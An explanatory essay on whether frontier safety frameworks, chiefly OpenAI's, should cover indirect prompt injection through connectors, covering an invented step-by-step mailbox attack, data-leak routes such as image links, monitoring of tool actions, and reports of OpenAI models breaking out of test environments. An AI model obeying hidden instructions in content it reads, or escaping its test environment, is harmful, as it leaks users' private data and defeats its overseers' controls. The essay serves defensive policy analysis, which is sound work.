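# Should frontier safety frameworks cover prompt injection through connectors?

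## What are connectors, prompt injection and frontier safety frameworks?

A connector lets an AI assistant read, and sometimes change, a user's data in another service, such as email, files or a calendar. For example, a person can ask ChatGPT to find a project brief in Google Drive, or ask Claude to post a message in Slack, and the assistant does this in that person's own account. An outsider who can put text where the assistant will read it while working for the user, for instance by sending an email, can hide instructions to the assistant in that text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or prompt injection for short.

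The companies that build these assistants also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. A typical risk is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers mostly handle prompt injection outside these frameworks, as part of product security. This is the work of finding, fixing and disclosing flaws in a product, usually through testing, patches and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws).

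### From permission to tool call

OpenAI now calls ChatGPT's connectors "apps" and bundles them in "plugins". To connect one, the user picks a service, signs in to an account and approves the requested permissions, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. The sign-in often uses OAuth, a standard that lets a service give another program limited access without sharing the user's password. In a company, an administrator may add a custom connector for everyone, but each employee must still link an account to use it, according to OpenAI's white paper on app security. The assistant can then reach roughly what the user can. Anthropic tells users of Claude, its assistant, that connecting a service lets Claude access and potentially modify data there, within the limits of the user's own account.

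A language model produces only text, so other software, called the harness, has to turn that text into action. The harness gives the model a list of available tools, such as "search mail" or "send mail". When the user asks for something, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and specifies its inputs. The harness runs the request with the user's credentials and adds the result to the model's context, the text it uses to generate its next output. The model then either answers the user or calls another tool.

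A system that works this way, using tools to carry out several steps towards a goal, is an agent. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes agents in much the same way. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat the agent as a combination of the model, the harness, the environment in which it acts and the user who delegates authority to it. They point out that a weak model can hold broad credentials. A new connector can therefore change what an agent can do to someone's data without any change to the model.

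Users can partly control how often the agent asks for confirmation before acting. ChatGPT's settings range from asking every time to, for some apps, allowing all actions without further confirmation. These settings don't change what ChatGPT can access; to cut off access, the user has to disconnect the app. Some users can also create tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. An outsider's email then both starts the agent and supplies the text it reads, though the task pauses if an action needs approval.

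### One email, step by step

Suppose that a user has connected a mailbox to an assistant and allowed it to read and send mail without asking each time. An invented attack might go like this:

1. An outsider sends the user an ordinary-looking email about an invoice. Further down, perhaps in type too pale for a person to notice, a paragraph directs any assistant handling the message to find the user's recent letters from the bank and forward them to an address that the outsider controls.
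2. The next morning the user asks the assistant to summarise the new mail.
3. The model calls the mail-search tool. The harness returns the messages, the outsider's among them, and their text joins the user's request in the model's context.
4. The model treats the hidden paragraph as part of the job. It searches for the bank letters, then calls the tool that sends mail.
5. The mail service receives a valid request from an authorised account and delivers the letters. The user gets a summary that may look entirely normal.

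Nobody stole a password, and every tool call stayed within the permissions the user had granted. From the fourth step on, the assistant is a hijacked agent, one that follows an outsider's injected instructions instead of its user's. The outsider is a third-party attacker, someone who is neither the developer nor the user and who acts through content the agent reads. Developers can filter a harmful sentence before it reaches a reader, as Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) observe in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, but they can't recall the letters once the assistant has emailed them.

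The term "indirect prompt injection" comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Most earlier work on such attacks had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an outsider could plant instructions in material that the model would later retrieve, and they foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, hold personal data and send messages. The term "prompt injection" predates their paper. Simon Willison, a software developer, says in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he coined it by analogy with an older attack on databases. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user is not the victim, as in the mailbox attack, but someone who tricks a model into producing output that its developer forbids.

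An injected instruction doesn't always work. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting these attacks, distinguishes between an injection being present in the input and an attack succeeding. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. One email attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 had a 50% success rate with a particular user request, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Such a figure applies only to one attack, one request and one version of the product. Attackers can also revise an attack in response to how the target and its defences behave, which testers call an adaptive attack.

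### Why the model has no firm line between data and instructions

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and careless software runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model offers no place to make that separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The developer's rules, the user's request and an outsider's email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens and pass through the same layers of computation.

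Developers can still make the model less likely to obey the wrong text, though they can't guarantee that it won't. They train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in third-party content. As *On Task, Off Track* (2026) describes this scheme, an email may supply facts and even guidance for the task but may not authorise a departure from it. Developers also put labels or markers around outside text, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), an early attempt to measure this separation, examined nine leading models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for it. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence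 about current ones, but the 2026 descriptions still show instructions and data sharing a single sequence.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the point into a theorem. They ask how well any method could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

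$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\right)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It ranges from 0, when they are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best possible method at telling them apart would be wrong once in a hundred times.

The proof holds for single words, because a word such as "you" starts out with the same numerical representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where a word's representation also reflects the words around it, the three authors assume without proof that the two sets overlap. They are independent researchers, and their work is a preprint. They conclude that nothing inside the model can guarantee perfect prevention, but they don't estimate how often attacks work in practice. Their conclusion doesn't cover systems in which something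 outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum describes one such design, CaMeL, which converts the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from.

David C's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that developers should limit what a language model can do if an attacker tricks it. In a "confused deputy" attack, someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C thinks language models are inherently confusable. OpenAI similarly compares the agent to a customer service worker whom some callers will eventually deceive, and whose employer caps the refunds each worker can give.

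### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three conditions that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Without access to private data, the agent has nothing to leak. If it reads only text that the user wrote, outsiders can't manipulate it. If it can't communicate externally, it can't send the data to the attacker.

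A mailbox can meet all three conditions by itself, because it holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and it can send mail. In the invented attack, the user could stop the attack by letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, by limiting which part of the inbox it can search, or by allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Each of these restrictions makes the assistant less useful. Leaks are also hard to block completely, because they don't require email. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by requesting an image from a web address that contains the data, or by offering the user a link to click. Different connectors can also meet different conditions. One may supply the private files and another the hostile text, so the danger appears only when a user switches both on.

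The trifecta describes data theft, but a hijacked agent can also do damage without sending data out. Hostile text alone can cause harm if the agent is able to delete files or rewrite calendar entries. OpenAI's analysis, which also covers this case, describes attacks in terms of a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

### How a frontier safety framework works

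Developers began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks published by December 2025. The frameworks differ a good deal, but most follow a common sequence.

A frontier safety framework starts with a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer then tests the model for the abilities that the path requires, trying to draw out everything the model can do so as not to underestimate it. It compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires specified safeguards.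 These may include tighter security against theft of the model and restrictions on what users can get from it. The developer then judges whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment. Developers usually publish the results when they launch the model.

For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model could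 find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. That finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. The previous month, OpenAI had said that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A framework is a standing policy, while a system card reports the safety tests and safeguards for a particular model or product at release. The two are easy to confuse because system cards often include results that the framework requires. Under a framework, a bad enough result is supposed to change the release decision, but a developer can put any test in a system card, including one for prompt injection, without committing to act on the result.

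In product security, by contrast, users take on some of the responsibility. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect its products to apps and the web. In *Elevated Risk labels*, the company acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks, chiefly prompt injection, and says that users should be able to decide whether to accept them.

The question is whether connectors should be handled more as frameworks handle the risks they cover, with developers required to complete and publish an assessment of a feature's risks, tests and safeguards (a pre-launch safety document) before releasing it. People who favour the present division argue that frameworks exist for catastrophes, that a leaked inbox is a serious but ordinary security failure, and that security teams who can ship a fix within days can deal with it better than a review built around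 model launches. Those who favour a change answer that prompt injection is a known weakness with no complete fix, that developers are connecting systems with this weakness to the private data of very large numbers of people, and that developers should show their safeguards are adequate before the feature goes live.

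## What do the frameworks cover, and where does prompt injection fall?

OpenAI has published two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy on the most serious risks from its models. The Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, covers the company's duties under new laws on frontier AI in California and the European Union. Neither text mentions prompt injection, but some of their wording could apply to a hijacked agent, and one clause in the Preparedness Framework could bring certain connectors under review before launch.

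### Is the Preparedness Framework still current?

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025 and is now rewriting it. It announced the rewrite on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most of the existing document dates to 2023, according to Axios.

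OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its safety framework by 18 November 2026. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes a framework still in preparation. That framework would set rules for safety cases, which here are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of going ahead with a training run. On 5 November, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical under its safety framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

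Version 2 is therefore still the version to consult, though OpenAI's practice has moved past it in places. For example, it sets no safeguards standard for Critical models and only commits OpenAI to halting further development until the company has one.

The rewrite could bring the framework closer to covering connectors. OpenAI wants the new version to reflect the environments models operate in as well as their capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. At each stage, the company judges whether its protections are adequate for the model's capabilities and access. A connector adds access without making the model more capable, so a rule that considers access as well as capabilities could cover it. But OpenAI requires the safety review for a model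 to move to the next stage, and a connector may be added long after the model's release to outsiders.

OpenAI's new monitoring is also relevant because it examines tool actions for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour, all of which a hijacked agent might show. In August OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain level of capability, and for any use of Astra with tools. By November it was monitoring its frontier models in most external settings too. OpenAI made these changes mainly because its own models had broken out of test environments. That is a different failure from following instructions in a stranger's email, but the same monitor may catch both.

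### What OpenAI tracks

Version 2 has three Tracked Categories, areas in which OpenAI measures its models against set thresholds before release. A model reaches the High threshold in each if it can do the following:

- **Biological and chemical:** give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
- **Cybersecurity:** automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.
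- **AI self-improvement:** speed up OpenAI's research as much as if every researcher had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

These thresholds measure how much a model can do, but a mailbox attack needs very little ability. The assistant only has to search the mail and send a message, which is what the user connected it to do. The harm comes from whose instructions it follows. Prompt injection doesn't fit the cybersecurity category either, because that category concerns models that people could use to attack other computer systems, and in prompt injection the model is the system under attack.

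OpenAI also lists five Research Categories. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its five criteria for tracking. One covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and another covers sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently in safety tests from how it would in real use. The other three are closer to the behaviour of a hijacked agent, though none fits it well:

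- **Long-range autonomy** means carrying out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. A hijacked agent does have human direction, from the attacker.
- **Undermining safeguards** covers a model's ability and tendency to act against the controls placed on it. An injected instruction could cause this, but OpenAI's examples, such as deception and collusion with the models that oversee it, suggest behaviour that starts with the model.
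- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** covers models that survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown and gather resources while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. OpenAI includes models that do this on explicit instruction and doesn't specify whose instruction, so an outsider's would seem to count. Forwarding someone's bank letters is a long way from this.

Adding prompt injection to the Research Categories would commit OpenAI to studying it and to publishing summaries where feasible. It wouldn't automatically create a launch condition.

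A footnote to OpenAI's definition of severe harm probably explains why prompt injection is missing from its framework. In it, OpenAI says that its "safety stack", meaning its safety measures as a whole, also addresses many risks below that level. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A risk's absence from the framework is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI neglects it.

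Persuasion is an example of a subject that OpenAI openly moved out of its framework. It was a category in the earlier version, but OpenAI removed it from version 2 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

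The framework doesn't give a similar explanation for prompt injection. The harm from one leaked mailbox is far below the threshold, so a reader can infer that the footnote covers it. But OpenAI doesn't make that argument in the framework or estimate the total harm hijacked agents could do.

### Which attackers does it have in mind?

When OpenAI selects safeguards, it considers two main ways severe harm could happen. A malicious user could get the model to help with an attack, or a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could cause the harm by itself. Prompt injection fits neither case, because the attacker is a third party. In the mailbox example, the user is honest, and the model may have no aim beyond doing what the text in front of it appears to require.

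One phrase in an appendix to OpenAI's framework comes close to covering prompt injection. OpenAI introduces its safeguards against misaligned models by referring to models that carry out severe harm because of "misalignment or subversion by an adversary". A successful prompt injection is a fairly literal case of such subversion. But the next sentence returns to misaligned models, and the rest of the appendix doesn't address subversion separately.

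Several of the safeguards that follow would nevertheless help against hijacking:

- training the model to follow the instruction hierarchy;
- having a second AI system watch the agent's actions;
- requiring a person to approve some of those actions;
- limiting the agent's tools, credentials and internet access.

OpenAI's suggested tests are less suited to the problem. To show that a model follows instructions, the company would look for consistent obedience to users in large-scale use or realistic testing. A model could do well on that test and still obey well-hidden instructions in an email, because most emails contain no attack. The suggested test for monitors is better. Testers train a deliberately hostile agent, or pretend to be one, and check whether the monitor catches it. That would give some evidence about hijacked agents too, since a monitor that watches actions can catch a harmful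 one regardless of why the agent took it.

OpenAI presents all of these as examples, not as a checklist for every launch. Their purpose is to reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI could judge a set of safeguards good enough for that purpose even if it still let some private data leak.

The appendix on security controls also covers ordinary product security. For models rated High, OpenAI requires adversarial testing of its corporate, research and product systems, and it encourages outsiders to report flaws through bug bounties. A flaw in a connector could reasonably count as a flaw in a product system. But OpenAI sets no maximum attack success rate for connectors and doesn't commit to publishing results for each one. It promises only to share key findings and measures from its security audits periodically with internal stakeholders and to summarise them for the public.

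### Is a connector a "significant new feature"?

The strongest textual argument for bringing connectors under the Preparedness Framework comes from its section on testing scope. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
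- any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, including some that only OpenAI's staff use;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the change means that an existing report no longer reasonably applies;
- a minor update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

OpenAI mentions three kinds of deployment change: letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and adding "significant new features". A connector that gives an assistant access to a user's entire mailbox sounds like a significant new feature, but the feature must also make one of two internal reports out of date.

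The Capabilities Report contains the results of tests in the Tracked Categories. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. Whether a connector makes either report outdated depends on the connector and the model.

Suppose first that OpenAI adds a mailbox connector to a model it has rated below High in every category. The Capabilities Report still applies, because searching someone's email doesn't make a model much better at designing a pathogen or finding flaws in software. OpenAI also tries to test models with their strongest settings, few refusals and the best supporting software, so its results should already include much of what tools add. The company writes Safeguards Reports for models that reach a threshold, so this model may not have one. On this reading, the framework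 doesn't cover the connector, however many people use it.

Suppose the connector controls automated laboratory equipment. The Critical biological threshold includes a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the entire process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. OpenAI's biological tests also check how well a model uses relevant tools, for instance to order materials online. This connector could therefore make the old Capabilities Report inadequate even if the model hadn't changed, and OpenAI would have to reassess the model.

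A mailbox connector could also trigger the clause if the model itself is more dangerous. In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI can argue that a model can't cause severe harm because it lacks the necessary permissions or channels to the outside world. If OpenAI relied on that argument for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and then gave the model access to customers' email and file stores, part of the argument would no longer hold and the report would need revision. This is a practical question for Astra, which OpenAI rates above High, and the answer would depend on how much OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies on limits that a new connector removes.

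The clause thus covers some connectors for some models, depending on the path to severe harm. Sensitive user data isn't enough on its own to bring a connector under the clause. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies. OpenAI commits to publishing results for major deployments, but not to publishing decisions that a feature falls outside the framework. When a connector launches without framework results, outsiders can't tell whether the committee excluded it or never considered it.

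If the framework did cover a connector, OpenAI would test the system in the Tracked Categories before launch and the committee would review the results. OpenAI's leadership would then make the final decision, which the board of directors could reverse. But the tests wouldn't have to include prompt injection. A connector could leak data in a tenth of attempted attacks and still pass, as long as the leaks opened no plausible path to severe harm.

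### The governance framework sets a lower bar

OpenAI's other framework sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. That dollar figure is at most a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. A prompt injection attack that emptied many companies' file stores at once could plausibly reach $1 billion in losses, though they would have to come from one incident. When OpenAI (2026) published the document, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the new framework supplements the older one.

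It names four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first two closely follow the Preparedness Framework, and their upper tiers repeat much of its wording on High and Critical models. The names of the other two could each be taken to describe prompt injection.

"Harmful manipulation" means manipulating people. OpenAI describes it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. In the mailbox attack, the outsider manipulates the assistant, and the user may never see the hidden paragraph, so the category wouldn't cover an assistant that quietly forwards bank letters. It could apply if attackers hijacked many assistants and made them give users slanted political summaries, because people would then be the final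 targets.

OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Including harmful manipulation in the governance framework would therefore add little to pre-launch testing, even if the term did extend to agents.

Loss of control fits prompt injection better. OpenAI defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes a model that evades its user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. During a successful injection, the user can no longer direct the assistant, and sending the user's private documents to a stranger closely resembles theft.

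In the rest of the passage, however, OpenAI says such risks may emerge from misalignment, self-improvement or deception by the model, and doesn't mention an outsider taking control. Its tiers rise with a model's autonomy and its ability to evade monitoring, so a highly capable model that resists nearly all hidden instructions would score much higher than a simple assistant that obeys every one. The tiers therefore don't measure whether a connector is safe from hijacking, although OpenAI calls most of them exploratory and may revise them.

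The governance framework also has its own rule on changes after launch. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its published assessment if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined, for example, if the model's "integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk. Read strictly, that phrase refers to building a model into OpenAI's own products, but it seems fair to include connectors because they extend those products.

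Here too, the risk must be one the framework recognises. A separate six-monthly check would probably miss connectors, because OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, and a new connector usually doesn't change them.

The table compares the main categories in OpenAI's two frameworks with the case of a hijacked agent.

| Category | Framework | What it covers | Does it fit a hijacked agent? |
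|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical; CBRN | Both | Models that help people make or use weapons | Only if the connector reaches something like laboratory equipment |
| Cybersecurity; cyber offence | Both | Models that enable attacks on computer systems | Only if the attacker uses the agent for a major attack on other systems |
| AI self-improvement | Preparedness; part of loss of control in the governance text | Models that greatly speed up AI research | No |
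| Research Categories | Preparedness | Autonomy, replication, evasion of tests and safeguards, nuclear risks | At the edges; most of the wording concerns the model's own conduct |
| Harmful manipulation | Governance | Large-scale manipulation of people | Only if the agent then manipulates people |
| Loss of control | Governance | Models that people can't reliably direct or shut down | Closest in wording, but OpenAI lists no outside attacker as a cause |

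### Other developers

Companies' frameworks have much in common, partly because developers borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing what to track, and that its two internal reports parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI also credits METR, in its governance framework, with first proposing the type of policy it draws on. The threats that most frameworks share (biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research) all grow as models become more capable, whereas the danger from a connector can grow while the model stays the same.

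Some developers depart from this pattern. METR describes the frameworks of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and the chipmaker NVIDIA as domain-specific. A framework organised around particular uses can address prompt injection more easily than one organised around catastrophes, because the risk depends heavily on what an assistant can read and do in a given job. For example, a business tool connected to a company's contracts needs different safeguards from a chatbot with no tools, even when both run on the same model.

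Elon Musk's company xAI is a different kind of exception because its model cards, which serve much the same purpose as system cards, have reported tests of agent hijacking. A developer can therefore publish hijacking results at launch with its other safety results, before the industry agrees on whether prompt injection belongs in a framework. To make the result a launch condition, the developer would also have to say in advance what score would stop the release.

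## Who handles a connector exploit today, and what gets published?

When someone reports a way to hijack an assistant through a connector, the developer's security staff normally check the report, decide how serious the flaw is, arrange a fix and agree with the finder on when to make it public. OpenAI has published its rules for most of these steps, so it is the main example here.

### From report to disclosure

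Suppose a researcher discovers that the invented mailbox attack works on ChatGPT and reports it through Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such reports within three business days, according to its November 2025 disclosure policy (OpenAI, 2025). Its security team then checks whether the flaw is real and judges its impact. Bugcrowd's standard scale gives most reports a starting priority, but OpenAI can change the priority and the reward at its sole discretion. It promises a detailed explanation when it downgrades a report.

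OpenAI and the researcher keep the details private while OpenAI works on a fix. Once OpenAI has a fix, or what it considers a sufficient mitigation, the two agree on a publication date. The researcher has to wait until the security team authorises publication, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. If she publishes early, she could lose the legal protection that OpenAI promises to people who follow its rules.

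This secrecy is reasonable because a published attack also gives other attackers instructions, but it means people keep using the connector without knowing about the flaw. For example, a researcher at the security company Radware reported a ChatGPT connector flaw through Bugcrowd in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The fix therefore took two and a half to three and a half months, and the public learned of the flaw at least 100 days after the report.

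This case weakens the claim that security teams can deal with these flaws in days, although one case is little evidence of OpenAI's usual speed, and the dates don't show whether OpenAI reduced the risk before the final fix. The public can also depend heavily on the finder for information, as the detailed account here came from Radware. OpenAI commits to listing a flaw on its own disclosure page only if the flaw has a public CVE number.

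### When does a flaw get a CVE number?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international catalogue of publicly disclosed security flaws. Each flaw gets a number and a record that names the affected product and the type of flaw, so that people know they are discussing the same one. OpenAI is one of the organisations authorised to assign these numbers, and it has the first opportunity to number flaws in its own products.

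OpenAI generally assigns a number to an important, exploitable flaw in software it distributes, such as a program that runs on the user's computer, but generally not to "server-side issues", meaning flaws in systems it runs itself. A flaw in the hosted version of ChatGPT would therefore usually get no number, even if it let an outsider read someone's mailbox. OpenAI's policy also excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities" such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. Prompt injection isn't among the examples, and an attack that leaks mailbox data would seem to fall within the policy's general scope, which includes threats to data confidentiality. The rule on server-side issues is therefore the clearer obstacle to getting a number.

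That rule reflects an old industry habit. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud companies used to disclose a flaw in a hosted service only if customers had to act. They didn't disclose flaws they had already fixed on their own servers, because customers had no update to install. Microsoft abandoned this practice in June 2024 and now assigns numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers need to act. It tags those records so that customers who don't want them can filter them out.

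The catalogue's rules favour Microsoft's approach. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) recommend disclosing and numbering a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. A connector flaw could meet the second condition even after a complete fix. A company whose staff had connected their mailboxes while the flaw existed might want to search its logs for signs of a leak, which it can't do if it never hears of the flaw.

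The programme also forbids organisations from deciding against assigning a number solely because a product uses cloud computing or AI. OpenAI's practice seems hard to reconcile with this rule, although the word "generally" allows exceptions, and OpenAI could give other reasons in a particular case.

OpenAI's refusal to assign a CVE number isn't final. If a flaw is already public and OpenAI declines to number it, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE Program must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If it is, that body must have another organisation assign the number within a further 72 hours. But someone has to ask for this, and the researcher may have little reason to once OpenAI has fixed the flaw and paid her.

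Some injections might not qualify under anyone's reading. When an attack gets past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique, the programme advises against counting that as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An email worded so that a filter misses it might therefore get no number. A bug that lets an assistant send private data out through a web link is a better candidate, because engineers can identify and repair it. The catalogue suits flaws in the software around the model better than it suits the underlying weakness, which is that the model doesn't firmly separate data from instructions. If a case is still unclear after a good-faith effort to decide, however, the programme recommends assigning a number.

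### Labels, Lockdown Mode and administrator settings

Patching deals with known attacks. For the remaining risk, OpenAI relies partly on warnings and settings. One warning is the Elevated Risk label, with which OpenAI acknowledges that the industry hasn't yet "fully addressed" prompt injection. OpenAI offers features with this label on an optional, early-access basis, and tells people to turn them on only if they understand the additional risks and are comfortable with them. Customers who do so have weaker contractual assurances for these features, because the standard warranties for OpenAI's generally available services don't cover them.

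OpenAI first applied its "Elevated Risk" label to a short list of features that were already in use. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company will remove the label from a feature once it decides that security advances have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. That decision resembles the judgement about safeguards in a frontier safety framework, but OpenAI makes it after people have started using the feature and names no test score the feature must reach.

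Lockdown Mode is stricter and turns off or limits features that could carry data out of a conversation, including live connectors, live web access, images in responses, file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own. ChatGPT can still browse the web, but only through saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting mainly removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the ability to communicate externally, so its protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

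In Lockdown Mode, OpenAI turns some features off entirely because it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. This is a demanding version of what supporters of pre-launch assessments want, but it applies only to people who choose the setting. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, which it designed for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. It offered the mode to organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

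Lockdown Mode switches off live connectors for personal accounts, so it doesn't give those users a safer way to use them. Company administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within each app, stay available in Lockdown Mode. For example, they might let the assistant read a calendar but not send mail. They can also check logs of which apps employees used and what data they shared, which could help them trace a leak. How well these controls work depends on each administrator's choices.

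### Who is responsible for what?

The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view of agent security in its June 2026 brief, calling it a shared responsibility. It divides the work among five groups:

- **Developers** of the underlying models anticipate how others are likely to use them, assess general risks and work on defences against prompt injection.
- **Deployers**, who offer agents to users, isolate the agents from other systems, limit their access, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep logs.
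- **Tool and harness providers** supply parts that developers and deployers build into their agents.
- **Third parties**, such as shops and websites that agents visit, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.
- **Users** decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to give it.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that the possible damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user has granted, which is a fair reason to help users understand the risks. But the user in the mailbox attack can't inspect the model, test it against hidden instructions or see how the harness handles an email. Her main choice is whether to connect the mailbox. OpenAI develops the model, runs the harness and offers the product, so for ChatGPT's own connectors, one company holds most of the responsibilities that the Forum assigns to three groups.

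The division makes more sense when different companies build the parts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes the problem this can create. One of its cases is HubSpot, a business software company whose customers can build agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will find, and its customers can't inspect how the model works. Each could do its part carefully without anyone testing the finished agent.

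The Forum also separates agent security from the danger of criminals using agents for cyberattacks. This matches the scope of the frontier safety frameworks, which cover such attacks but mostly leave out agent security. The brief recommends many safeguards and calls for rigorous evaluation, but it doesn't make any of the five groups responsible for deciding whether an agent is safe enough to release.

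### Where injection already counts as a safety problem

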